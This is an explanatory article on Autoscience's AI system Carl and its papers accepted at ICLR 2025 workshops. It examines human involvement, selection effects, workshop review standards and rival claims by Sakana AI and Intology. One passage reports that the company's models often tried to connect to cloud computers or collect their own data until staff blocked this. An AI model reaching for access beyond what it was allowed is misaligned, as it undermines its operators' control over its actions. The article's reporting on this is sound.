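# Autoscience's AI system Carl and its papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops

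## What Carl is and what happened at ICLR 2025

Carl is an AI system that the Autoscience Institute, a small Californian start-up, built to do machine learning research. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and produces a paper about the result. In early March 2025, Autoscience announced that papers by Carl had passed peer review at workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference held in Singapore that April. The workshops had accepted three of four submissions. The company called Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

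It is largely true that an AI wrote scientific papers and that unsuspecting reviewers at a top conference accepted them. However, the papers were accepted at workshops, not in the conference's main programme, and were probably only a few pages long. People at Autoscience contributed to at least some of them, and the company said it had withdrawn them weeks before the conference opened.

### An agent built on language models

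A large language model is a neural network that its developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT runs on one. By itself, such a model only turns text into more text. An agent is a program that gives the model a goal, runs the code or literature search the model writes, feeds the result back in, and repeats. Eliot Cowan, who runs Autoscience, made roughly this distinction in the science magazine Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. He said Carl differs from a chatbot in that his company designed it to generate and test ideas and produce findings.

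Companies can build an "AI scientist" (a system meant to go from idea to written paper) without training the underlying models themselves. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* describes one example, The AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It runs on existing models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Sakana's team built the pipeline that connects them. Carl also used other companies' models. According to the trade outlet AI News (2025), Autoscience's staff sometimes copied output by hand from new OpenAI models that software could not yet call directly.

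Machine learning is a convenient field for trying this because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer, so an agent that can write and run code can, in principle, do the whole job without a laboratory.

Autoscience was founded in 2024 and has six employees, according to *Autoscience Institute*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In. Cowan had earlier worked on machine learning at MIT and at X, the speculative-projects arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He told the trade journalist Brian Buntz that Carl began as a way to get through coursework (*Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*, 2025). Facing several final projects for machine learning seminars at once, he found the work "quite systematic and repetitive" and wrote software to see how much of it a language model agent could do. Buntz reports that the software sped up one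 project so much that Cowan concluded AI systems were close to automating AI research. The company's stated aim became to condense ten years of such research into one.

Cowan also told Buntz that the company wanted reviewers' approval because peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". That is a reasonable motive, and scientists share it. But most of what the public knows about Carl comes from Autoscience, which has a product to sell, through reporters who largely relayed what the company told them.

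### How a machine learning conference reviews papers

In computer science, conference papers have the standing that journal articles have in most other sciences. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the Sakana AI team's paper on The AI Scientist, calls top conferences the field's "primary and most prestigious venues" for rigorously reviewed work. Machine learning researchers usually rank ICLR among the top three, alongside NeurIPS and ICML.

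The procedure is much the same at all of them. Authors upload a manuscript with their names removed, and the organisers send it to several other researchers in the field, who each write a report and give a score. The review is "double-blind", meaning that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. An organiser then weighs the reports and makes the decision, which is called the meta-review and can go against the average score. At the main conference, authors also answer the reviewers and revise their papers, but workshop review generally doesn't include this exchange.

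What an acceptance is worth depends on which part of the conference grants it.

The main track is the conference's own selective programme, and its papers count as full publications. ICLR accepted 32 percent of main-track submissions in 2025, according to Yamada and colleagues.

A workshop is a meeting on a narrower theme, usually a day long, hosted by the conference but organised by outside researchers. It has its own reviewers and a lower bar for acceptance than the main track. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes the format as an informal venue for "works in progress and future directions", and many main-track papers begin as workshop papers. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80 percent of submissions, according to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) in an earlier report on The AI Scientist. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals in 2025, twice as many workshops as in 2024, and organisers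 expected 3,685 submissions in total, according to that year's workshop chairs (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, *Workshops at ICLR 2025*).

Tiny papers are an even shorter format, which ICLR's diversity chairs created in 2023 to bring in underrepresented and non-traditional researchers. ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back* gives the original limit as two pages of main content and the purpose as sharing early results and pilot ideas. For 2025, the conference closed its central tiny papers track and told each workshop to run its own. Workshops set their own page limits. One call for papers from that year offered a short format of three to five pages and a tiny format of up to two.

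### The record, in order

Workshops at ICLR 2025 had separate timetables. For example, the organisers of the workshop that Sakana AI chose set a deadline of 3 February and promised decisions by 5 March, according to the call that Williams circulated. Autoscience received its decisions slightly before 5 March.

On 3 March 2025, AI News reported Autoscience's announcement, which said Carl had written "multiple academic papers that passed peer review at workshops". AI News said the papers were accepted in "the Tiny Papers track" at ICLR. It also reported that Autoscience had already withdrawn them, on the grounds that conferences had no rules yet for work of this kind. The company said it would propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025 for research by autonomous systems.

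Autoscience also published a technical report and the reviews of at least two of the papers. Sakana AI describes both in a footnote to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), stressing the human help involved and the reviewers' low scores. This is a competitor's account, since Sakana AI was claiming a first of its own that spring, but it quotes from the report and refers readers to the published reviews.

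Buntz reported on 26 April 2025, the day before the workshops opened, that three of four submissions had been accepted. By then, an improved version of Carl had developed an idea from one of the early submissions into a full-length paper, which an ICLR 2025 workshop had also accepted. Autoscience told Buntz that people had made only minor edits, to citations and formatting. The paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, examines the point at which a language model's refusal of a request is determined. It reports that a simple classifier, using the model's internal state at the first token of its answer, predicts refusal with 93.1 percent accuracy.

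The workshops took place in Singapore on 27 and 28 April.

In September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah cited the acceptances in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* as evidence that computer science venues do not automatically exclude AI-generated work. They classified Carl as a tool that assists human scientists rather than as a fully automated system.

The case reached a general readership on 26 January 2026, when Undark published a long article by the science journalist Claudia López Lloreda. She opened with Carl's papers, written "with varying levels of human input". Reviewers had considered them alongside other submissions, without knowing that the author was an AI system, and had accepted three of four. She then discussed Sakana AI's system and Robin and Kosmos, two research agents from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, and how such systems might affect science. Critics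 told Undark that they feared a flood of poor papers, a loss of trust in findings and fewer places for young researchers. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the three researchers behind the September paper, described himself as "more on the optimistic side" about discovery but shared the worry about low-quality output. López Lloreda used Carl mainly as an opening example and wrote little about it afterwards.

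Autoscience was still citing the result in a press release of 18 March 2026 announcing $14 million in new funding. The company called its lab the "first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed scientific research paper", followed by "ICLR 2025 workshop" in brackets.

### Where the accounts differ

Most of the disagreements between these accounts are small, but a couple of them change what a reader would conclude.

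The largest problem with the coverage is how it describes the venue. Undark writes that reviewers found the papers "good enough for the conference", and mentions neither workshops nor tiny papers. A reader who knows the field would take that to mean the main track, which rejects about two thirds of submissions, but all of Carl's known acceptances were at workshops. AI News names "the Tiny Papers track" as though ICLR still had one. Given the change of rules for 2025, the papers must have gone into tiny or short tracks that individual workshops ran. Autoscience told Buntz that it had submitted to standard ICLR workshops, while Sakana AI objected that the track had lower requirements than most. Both descriptions can be true of a tiny papers track inside an ordinary workshop.

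AI News reported on 3 March that Autoscience had withdrawn Carl's early papers. The paper by Carl on ICLR's website, listed with its title and abstract, is the full-length one that Autoscience announced more than seven weeks later. As far as the listing shows, the company did not withdraw that one. Why it changed course is unclear. Neither Buntz's April article nor Undark's article mentions the withdrawal, and Undark's leaves the impression that the three accepted papers went on to appear at the conference.

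Buntz treats the later paper as separate from the original four, which brings the total to at least five submissions and four acceptances. Undark's count of three acceptances from four submissions covers only the early batch, which Autoscience withdrew.

Some basic facts are missing from the coverage altogether. AI News, Buntz and Undark do not name the workshops that accepted Carl's papers, nor do they give titles for the four early submissions. In Sakana AI's footnote two of them are simply "Paper 1" and "Paper 2". The full-length paper is therefore the only one of Carl's ICLR papers whose title and findings are easy to check, and it was the work of an improved system, after the announcement that made Carl known. (Accounts even differ on whether Cowan is Autoscience's founder, as Buntz has it, or a co-founder, as in Undark. Nothing here turns on that.)

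### Four claims in one headline

"AI system's papers pass peer review at top conference" sounds like a single fact. It runs together four claims, which need different evidence:

- An AI did the research. This depends on what Autoscience's staff did at each stage, including which projects they let continue and which results they chose to submit.
- The research passed peer review. Something certainly did, but a workshop's tiny papers track asks much less of a paper than the phrase suggests to most readers.
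- The research was therefore sound and new. Reviewers of short workshop papers seldom rerun experiments, so their approval is weak evidence that the results are right. The better test is the work itself, and here the full-length paper matters most.
- AI research is therefore being automated. Even a sound paper that a machine wrote unaided would be one paper, in a field that produces thousands every month.

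Most of the headline's persuasive force comes from the "therefore" in the last two claims. Someone could accept that Carl's papers passed review fairly but doubt that their findings were correct, or accept the findings but doubt that a few workshop papers reveal much about the future of research. Someone could also doubt the evidence from Carl and still believe the last claim because of what other systems have done since.

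## How much of the work Carl did itself

Whether an AI did the research depends on what counts as doing it. Research involves choosing a question, designing a test, running it, judging whether the result is worth reporting, and writing it up. Software can do almost all of this work while a person makes most of the decisions, or the reverse.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, describe two laboratory set-ups in which a machine does only part of the work. In one, a liquid-handling robot follows a script and performs every operation, but a person selects the experiments. In the other, an optimisation program selects each experiment and a person performs it. Most people would call both set-ups automated, so Xu and colleagues assess the whole arrangement, including the human decisions, rather than just the machine.

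Carl's autonomy at each step is a matter of who chose what to do, who did it, and who checked the result. A system is fully autonomous at a step only if it does all three itself. A person who checks the work without changing it still reduces the system's autonomy, because going ahead depends on that person's approval.

Scales that give a system a single level tend to obscure the difference between doing the work and being in charge of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, has five levels and reserves the second-highest for systems that chain several stages together, from idea to report. Carl would probably qualify for that level. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, based on how much people intervene. Carl would probably be on the third-lowest, where a system joins up several research tasks but people control the programme and step in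 repeatedly. Both placements are reasonable, because the first scale mostly tracks who does the work and the second mostly tracks who is in charge. *Autonomous Research Agents* also warns that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement.

### Carl's three stages

AI News, following Autoscience's announcement, divides Carl's work into three stages.

In the first stage, ideation, Carl takes in published papers, picks out possible research directions and generates hypotheses. In the second stage, experimentation, it writes code to test a hypothesis, runs the code and plots the results. In the third, presentation, it turns the results into a paper with figures and conclusions.

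The full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, examines whether a refusal already shows at the first token of a language model's answer. According to Autoscience, Carl itself extracted the model's internal states, fit a classifier to them, and then altered the states to see whether the model's decision changed.

Luo and colleagues mark all three of Carl's stages as "semi-automated with human feedback". They also list Carl as closed-source, whereas Sakana AI has released its system's code. The coverage doesn't explain how Carl ranks its hypotheses, how many language models it combines or what each one does.

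Autoscience also limited what Carl could do. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that the company's models commonly tried to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that the company had "completely blocked off" Carl's ability to do so for these experiments. He told Undark that the standards built into Carl also rule out using human subjects or sensitive data. These sensible precautions didn't help Carl do the work, but they meant that Autoscience's engineers had narrowed the range of testable hypotheses before Carl proposed any. Because Carl couldn't collect data, it had to use existing data or generate its own, and it isn't clear who picked the datasets.

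### What people did

The most detailed list of human contributions comes from AI News. Sakana AI quotes some of the same items from Autoscience's technical report, and Buntz reports what the company said about the full-length paper. Put together, they give this picture:

| What people did | First paper | Other early papers | Full-length paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave "continue" or "stop" signals at set points | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
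| Corrected citations and formatting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied output by hand from models that software could not call | Occasionally | Occasionally | Not stated |
| Helped write the related-work section | Yes | No | No |
| Polished the language | Yes | No | No |

AI News describes the first three items as general features of how Carl worked at the time, so the entries for individual early papers are inferences. The last two items are better supported, because Autoscience said that updates to Carl had made help with related work and language unnecessary after the first paper. Sakana AI leaves out that qualification, and its footnote reads as though people had written parts of all the papers.

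Autoscience claims that people edited only the citations and formatting of the full-length paper. If so, they didn't help with the prose. But they could still have sent a "continue" signal or pasted in another model's output, since neither is an edit, which is why some entries are marked "not stated".

Some of this help was clerical. Staff copied text by hand as a stopgap for new OpenAI models and Deep Research tools that had no application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program calls another. If a staff member pasted in whatever came back, they were only transferring text. Staff would have shaped the work if they had run a prompt several times and kept the answer they liked best, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they did.

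Human help with the related-work section is more substantial, because that section makes the case that the work is new by describing earlier research and what the paper adds to it. So people contributed to the first paper's argument as well as its style.

Fixing the layout of a reference is trivial, but replacing a wrong reference corrects a false statement about earlier research, and language models are prone to such errors. Sakana AI left its system's papers unedited and found that one of them credited a standard type of neural network to a 2016 textbook author instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. Readers could see that mistake, but they can't tell how many such errors Carl made because Autoscience's staff checked its references before submission.

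### Whether a stop signal shapes the research

According to AI News, people gave "continue" or "stop" signals to avoid wasting computing power, and this guidance "does not influence the specifics of the research itself".

That is probably true in a narrow sense. Stopping one project doesn't change the code in another. If a person only tells Carl to continue a given project, Carl still produced the hypothesis, the experiment and the text.

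However, the signals determine which projects become papers. If Carl proposes ten hypotheses and a person stops eight of them as dull, the remaining two reflect that person's sense of what is interesting, even if nobody has rewritten anything. Many scientists would say that choosing a good problem is the hardest part of their job, so it would be odd not to count that choice as part of the work when the person making it is supervising an AI system.

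The timing of the human go-ahead also matters. Luo and colleagues write that Carl has human checkpoints after the idea, the experiments and the writing, and that experts must verify the output at each one before the system can proceed. At the first checkpoint, a person can judge only how promising an idea looks, but by the second they can see the results. If people tend to stop projects with disappointing results, the surviving papers will make both the hypotheses and the system look better than they are. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem inside automated systems, comparing it to trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the one that did well.

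The third checkpoint is hard to reconcile with Autoscience's explanation. By the time a paper is finished, Carl has already used nearly all the computing power the project will need, so stopping then saves little. A "stop" at that point is a judgement that the paper isn't good enough.

Some stop signals may well have been harmless. A person might have ended a run because the code kept crashing or the budget had run out, and a short script could apply either rule. A log of the signals, with a reason for each, would show how much judgement went into them. Without one, the claim that the signals had no influence is hard to accept.

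### One good paper in a hundred runs

A small calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a system produces an acceptable paper in only 5 percent of its runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance that all of a hundred runs fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.6 percent. The chance of at least one acceptable paper is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

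or about 99 percent. On average, there will be five.

A paper drawn at random from this pile has a 5 percent chance of being acceptable, but a person with perfect judgement could find an acceptable one in 99 out of 100 such piles. The system is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the person. Someone who saw only the chosen paper would greatly overestimate the system.

Yamada and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected 52 percent of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 17 percent of those the other rejected. A person who made errors at those rates when judging 5 acceptable papers and 95 unacceptable ones would on average approve 2.4 acceptable papers and about 16 unacceptable ones. Only about 13 percent of the approved papers would be acceptable, which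 is better than 5 percent but far below 99 percent. Someone who can also read the code and rerun the experiments, as Autoscience said its staff did, ought to do better than a committee that sees little beyond the manuscript.

The assumption that runs are independent also matters. A system might always fail on nine topics out of ten and succeed half the time on the tenth. Its average success rate would still be 5 percent, but a hundred runs on one randomly chosen topic would have only about a 10 percent chance of producing a good paper. The person who chose the topic would then contribute more than the person who selected the paper.

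The 5 percent is an illustration, since Autoscience's reported figures don't include a success rate per run. "Three accepted out of four" counts only papers that people had already approved for submission. Neither AI News nor Buntz reports how many projects people stopped or how many finished papers they held back.

The total number of papers Carl wrote greatly affects how much the three acceptances show about its ability. If Carl had written only four papers and Autoscience had submitted them all, Carl's success rate would have to be much higher than 5 percent, because a system with that rate would get three of four papers accepted only about once in 2,000 attempts. If Autoscience had chosen the best four from a hundred, the three acceptances would be much weaker evidence.

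Even so, human selection probably doesn't fully explain the acceptances. If only 5 percent of a system's papers were acceptable, a person who picked four with the NeurIPS committee's error rates would get three or more accepted less than 1 percent of the time. If half were acceptable, about 74 percent of the papers that person approved would be acceptable, which is close to what happened. Four papers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Autoscience's staff may have been unusually good at picking. The most likely explanation is that Carl could fairly often write a paper good enough for an undemanding track, and that human selection improved the odds.

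Cowan has since described selection as part of the company's method. In *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026), he recommends having 100 systems work independently towards one goal and "taking the best of the results that come out". He was talking about Autoscience's systems a year later, so this isn't evidence of how the company chose Carl's papers. A program can choose the best result when the goal has a score, such as the accuracy of a customer's model. But a research paper has no comparable score, so somebody has to decide whether it's any good.

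Sakana AI's team met the same objection. They had chosen three of about forty machine-generated ideas, run each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready for review. Human research groups do discard most of their ideas, and nobody concludes that a student didn't write a paper because the supervisor preferred it to someone else's. In 2026, Yamada and colleagues added that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the chosen papers in the same final form, along with others, at a greater total cost.

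Both replies are right about where the text came from. If no one interfered with a run, its words and results are the system's, however many other runs were discarded. But the second reply doesn't address reliability, because the bad papers would also have existed without the filtering. The comparison with a professor also implies a good deal of human involvement, since deciding what is ready to submit is an ordinary part of research and nobody would describe the professor's students as working unsupervised.

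The second reply also fits Carl less well than it fits Sakana AI's system. It holds only if stopping one run has no effect on later ones. Carl's full-length paper developed an idea from an early submission. If a person chose that idea, they also chose the paper's subject, but Buntz doesn't report who made the choice. Cowan also told him that Autoscience was feeding the results of its studies back into the research its systems draw on. Under that arrangement, later projects can't build on one that someone stopped early.

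### What "AI-written" can mean for each paper

Developers describe similar mixtures of human and machine work differently. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports on a paper accepted at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. The researchers used their AI system for parts of the work, verified the results thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and they describe the paper as the work of humans using a tool. The company Intology presented a paper by its system Zochi as an AI's achievement, although, as Scientific American notes, people verified the results and dealt with the reviewers.

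Carl's first paper falls between the ALIFE paper and Carl's later ones in how much of the work AI did. Carl produced the hypothesis, the experiments and a draft, while people helped with the related-work section and the language. Sakana AI is a competitor, but its phrase "partially AI-generated" is a fair description of this paper.

For the other early papers, "AI-written" fairly describes the prose, although people corrected the references. "End-to-end", the term Cowan used with Buntz, is too strong, because people decided at set points whether each project would continue. Those decisions are as much a part of the research as the code is.

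The full-length paper has the best claim to being Carl's own work. If Autoscience's account is accurate, Carl wrote essentially all of it, so it is reasonable to call it AI-written. Calling the research autonomous would require knowing who picked the idea from the earlier batch and whether anyone gave Carl the go-ahead along the way. Cowan's remarks in the same interview were more modest than the headline. He said that people were still better at planning over long periods and described full autonomy "without human intervention" as something the company was working towards.

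## What passing peer review meant at a workshop

In spring 2025, Autoscience and Sakana AI each announced that a paper by its AI system had passed peer review at an ICLR workshop. They meant different things by "passed", which can refer to any of four steps.

Reviewers score a paper, and its average score is above or below the acceptance threshold. The organiser can then recommend either acceptance or rejection in a meta-review, and the workshop makes the formal decision. An accepted paper appears in the programme, on a website or in published proceedings, unless its authors withdraw it.

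For most papers these steps agree, so researchers rarely bother to separate them. For the papers by Carl and The AI Scientist they came apart:

| Paper | Scores above the line | Favourable meta-review | Acceptance | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's early papers | No, on average, according to Sakana AI | Yes, for three of four | Yes, for three of four | No, Autoscience withdrew them |
| Carl's full-length paper | Not stated | Implied by the acceptance | Yes | Title and abstract on ICLR's website |
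| The AI Scientist's best paper | Yes | Organisers held none | No formal decision | No, Sakana AI withdrew it |

### Carl's scores and the tiny papers tracks

Citing Autoscience's technical report, Sakana AI says in a footnote to its announcement that Carl's papers received, "on average, a rejection recommendation from reviewers". The tiny papers track still accepted them, which Sakana AI attributes to the track's aim of being inclusive.

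This is a competitor's account, but it is probably right, since anyone could have checked it against the reviews Autoscience had published. Autoscience also told Buntz in April why it thought its result was better than Sakana AI's. The reasons he relays don't include the reviewers' scores, but they do include passing meta-review, which a company would stress if the organisers had been kinder than the reviewers.

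It is less clear which papers "on average" covers. If it covers all four submissions, the rejected paper could have lowered the average. For example, three accepted papers averaging 6 and a rejected one averaging 3 would give 5.25. On a scale where 6 is the lowest favourable mark, that is a rejection on average, even though three of the four papers scored favourably. But Sakana AI says the track accepted the works "despite that", and cites the reviews of Paper 1 and Paper 2, so at least those two were probably accepted with scores that would normally have led to rejection.

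Accepting a paper against the reviewers' advice fits the purpose of the tiny papers format, which ICLR had created to bring in newcomers. When the conference handed tiny papers over to the workshops for 2025, it let each workshop set its own evaluation criteria and publication plans, according to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*. Tiny papers therefore had no common standard or single acceptance rate that year.

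The organiser of a track for beginners' two-page papers has to decide whether each paper is worth discussing at the workshop. Reviewers who are used to full papers may mark these down for having too few experiments, and a sensible organiser would allow for that. A student whose paper is accepted gets a reason to attend, comments from established researchers and a line on a CV. None of this was useful to Carl, and its developer, Autoscience, was a company looking for credibility. Double-blind reviewers can't tell from the text whether a paper came from a student or a company's AI system.

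Acceptance from an inclusive track partly reflects a policy of encouraging newcomers. It is still some evidence of quality, since reviewers and organisers turned down one of Carl's four early submissions. But the scores are a better guide than the decisions to what experts thought of the papers.

### Sakana AI's test at ICBINB

Sakana AI arranged its test with the organisers of a single workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which invites papers on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that didn't work. The AI Scientist wrote three of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. The company settled on three after discussions with the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which.

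People also steered the system while it was producing about forty ideas. According to the 2025 report by Yamada and colleagues, the first half of the ideas, prompted by the workshop's theme, were all on core machine learning topics. The team then changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as agriculture, finance and public health, and picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second. The system kept to the workshop's four-page limit without human editing.

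The repository for Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* experiment lists the workshop's scores for all three papers. A paper on compositional regularisation scored 6, 7 and 6, one on detecting crop pests scored 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled training data scored 3, 3 and 3. On the workshop's form, a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 7 means a good paper. Only the paper on compositional regularisation averaged above the threshold, at 6.33.

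That paper tests a way to make neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions they haven't seen. During training, The AI Scientist penalised large changes in the network's internal representation from one step of the input to the next. The penalty didn't improve results much and sometimes made them worse, which the paper reports as a negative result.

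The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure. They also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked, and tests on more than one type of network and on tasks other than artificial arithmetic. One of the two reviewers who gave a 6 praised how well the paper suited the workshop's theme and chose a confidence rating of 2, which on the form means the reviewer "quite likely" did not understand central parts of the paper.

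According to Yamada and colleagues, the paper ranked in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions, which would put it at about 19th of 43. ICBINB accepted 70 percent, or about 30 papers, so the paper would have been about 11 places above the cutoff.

The workshop never decided whether to accept the paper. Sakana AI had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome, so the organisers skipped the meta-review. Sakana AI defines "passing" as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and it concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Yamada and colleagues report, in the version of their article that *Nature* published in March 2026, that the organisers later told them they would in all likelihood have accepted it. That is credible given where the paper ranked. However, a caption in the same article describes the paper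 as "accepted via peer review", which goes beyond the team's own definition of passing.

The team also reviewed the three papers by the standards of ICLR's main track. It concluded that none was good enough for the main track and that only one, the paper the workshop's reviewers had preferred, was good enough for a workshop. Yamada and colleagues considered even that paper only "a borderline accept" and had found faults in it that the reviewers missed. Sakana AI had an incentive to judge its own system generously, so this unfavorable verdict is fairly persuasive.

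### Autoscience's case for Carl

Autoscience told Buntz that Carl's result was stronger. Carl's papers had a higher acceptance rate, three of four against one of three, and had gone through meta-review. Autoscience had also sent them to standard workshops, whereas it regarded ICBINB as a niche venue for negative results.

The difference in acceptance rates is weak evidence that Carl was the better system. Together, the two systems had seven papers and four successes, counting The AI Scientist's good scores as a success. Four successes can be distributed among seven papers in 35 ways, and in 13 of those Carl gets at least three. If the systems were equally good and their venues equally strict, a gap at least this large in Carl's favour would therefore occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The venues probably weren't equally strict, because Autoscience had used a track designed to welcome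 beginners.

Unlike The AI Scientist's paper, Carl's early papers went through the whole review process, including the meta-review, and were formally accepted. But a meta-review makes acceptance harder only for papers with good scores. It can also lead to the acceptance of a paper with poor scores, and if Sakana AI's account is right, at least two of Carl's papers needed that.

Autoscience also has a point about ICBINB. Most research ideas fail, including those of AI systems, and a venue that welcomes failures will consider work that other workshops might find uninteresting. Sakana AI anticipated this objection, arguing that science needs a place to publish negative results and that it had picked ICBINB for its broad scope, since most workshops stick to one topic. Sakana AI is right about negative results, but that doesn't show that ICBINB was a hard test. The scores of the other two papers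 are better evidence for its side, because they show that a suitable theme wasn't enough to persuade reviewers. Both companies chose venues that suited their systems, as human authors do.

Autoscience's best answer is the paper *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*. Because a workshop accepted it at full length, a lenient policy on tiny papers can't explain the acceptance. It is also the only paper in this dispute listed on ICLR's website. Workshops decide whether to publish proceedings, so a listing there isn't necessarily a publication in the way that a main-track paper is, but it goes further than an acceptance followed by a withdrawal.

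Buntz doesn't report the reviewers' scores, so it is hard to tell whether the paper was accepted comfortably or through another generous decision. It is also a single paper from a prolific system. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read, but he didn't say how many of those were candidates for submission.

### Zochi and the argument over who was first

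Intology said that a paper by its system Zochi had passed review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Papers are much harder to get into the main proceedings than into a workshop.

Scientific American notes that people dealt with the reviewers for Zochi. This matters because, at a main conference, a good response to criticism can win acceptance for a paper that reviewers were inclined to reject. Carl and The AI Scientist probably never had to defend their work. By Intology's account, Zochi met the highest standard of the three systems, but it had human help during the review.

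Which system was first depends on what has to happen to the paper and how much people may help:

- If a workshop must formally accept the paper and some human editing is fine, Carl was first. Scientific American reports Autoscience's statement that ICLR workshops accepted its papers before The AI Scientist's success.
- If nobody may touch the text, The AI Scientist was first, provided that good scores count as passing without a decision.
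- If a main conference must accept the paper, Zochi has the best claim of the three, provided that people may check the results and deal with reviewers.
- If a main conference must accept the paper and people may not help at all, none of them qualifies.

Sakana AI and Autoscience each describe their results in terms that exclude the other's. Sakana AI claims the first "fully AI-generated" paper to pass peer review, which excludes Carl's papers because Autoscience's staff edited them. Autoscience stresses the meta-review, which excludes the paper by Sakana's system, The AI Scientist.

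Autoscience's claim also changed. In March 2025, the company claimed that Carl's short papers were the first peer-reviewed papers by an AI. By late April, according to the headline of Buntz's article, it was saying that Carl had "just" written the first one, this time based on the full-length paper.

In *Nature*, Sakana AI's Yamada and colleagues present their paper as "an example" of a fully AI-generated manuscript passing peer review. In the preprint version, they call it "the first instance". Scientific journals often discourage claims to be first, so the editors may be responsible for the milder wording.

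It matters little which company got its results first. Sakana AI itself describes Autoscience's submissions as concurrent with its own, and both companies submitted to workshops at the same conference. The order of their results also doesn't show which system did better research.

### What three acceptances out of four are worth

Suppose that Carl's early papers were exactly as good as the average submission to a workshop like ICBINB, which accepted 70 percent. The chance of getting at least three acceptances from four papers is then

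4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.65

The first term covers the four ways in which exactly one paper can fail, and the second covers the case in which all four succeed. With the 32 percent acceptance rate of ICLR's main track, the same calculation gives

4 × 0.32³ × 0.68 + 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.10

Four average papers would match or beat Carl's record of three acceptances out of four about 65 percent of the time at such a workshop, but only about 10 percent of the time in the main track. Because of this difference, it matters that Undark reported the acceptances without mentioning workshops.

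The calculation assumes that every paper has the same chance of acceptance and that the decisions are independent. Independence is doubtful, since four papers by one system probably share its strengths and weaknesses. If they do, very good and very bad records are both more likely than calculated.

The 70 percent is the shakiest input. It is ICBINB's rate, and nothing indicates that Carl's papers went there. A proper calculation would use the rates of the workshops that reviewed Carl's papers, and preferably of their tiny papers tracks, but Autoscience's announcement as reported doesn't name the workshops. The answer is quite sensitive to this:

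| Acceptance rate of the venue | Chance of at least three acceptances from four average papers |
|---|---|
| 32% (ICLR main track, 2025) | 10% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% (ICBINB, 2025) | 65% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% |

A track meant to be inclusive could easily have had an acceptance rate at the upper end of the range, where three acceptances out of four would be no better than expected.

Four decisions are also too few to estimate precisely how often workshops would accept Carl's papers. With three acceptances in four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent. Sakana AI's sample is also too small. If three average papers were submitted to ICBINB, one or none would be accepted about 22 percent of the time, so one acceptance in three doesn't show that The AI Scientist's papers were below average. The three scores of 3 for the paper on mislabelled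 data are better evidence of that.

None of this makes Carl's record unimpressive. The average workshop submission comes from trained people, often doctoral students, who thought it worth sending. A program that could reliably match them, even in a short format, would have been a considerable achievement in early 2025. The reviewers' scores suggest Carl's early papers fell somewhat short of that, and the acceptance rate isn't enough to tell whether they did.

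### How much depends on the reviewers

Even a main-track decision is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. The error rates from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment that Yamada and colleagues cite imply that a second committee would accept only 48 percent of the papers the first had accepted, and 17 percent of those it had rejected.

To see how much better this is than a lottery, it helps to know what share of papers each committee accepted. If the committees were equally strict, each accepted about as many papers that the other rejected as the other way round. Writing *a* for the share that each accepted,

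0.52 × *a* = 0.17 × (1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.25. So before anyone had reviewed it, a typical paper had about a 25 percent chance with either committee. An acceptance by one committee raised its chance with the other to 48 percent. Perfectly consistent committees would have raised it to 100.

The two committees agreed on 73 percent of the papers, compared with about 63 percent if each had accepted a quarter of them at random. A committee that rejected every paper would have agreed with a normal one about 75 percent of the time, because most papers are rejected.

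For this reason, Yamada and colleagues also use balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of agreement on accepted and rejected papers. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure, and the human committees scored 66 percent. The team's automated reviewer, a program that grades papers, also scored 66 percent when predicting ICLR's 2025 decisions. The researchers take this as a sign that their program works about as well as human reviewers, though it is at least as much a sign of how little human reviewers agree with each other.

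If a main-track committee accepted three papers by an AI system, a second committee would accept all three only about 11 percent of the time, assuming each paper had an independent 48 percent chance of being accepted again. The system would usually have fewer acceptances to report for the same papers.

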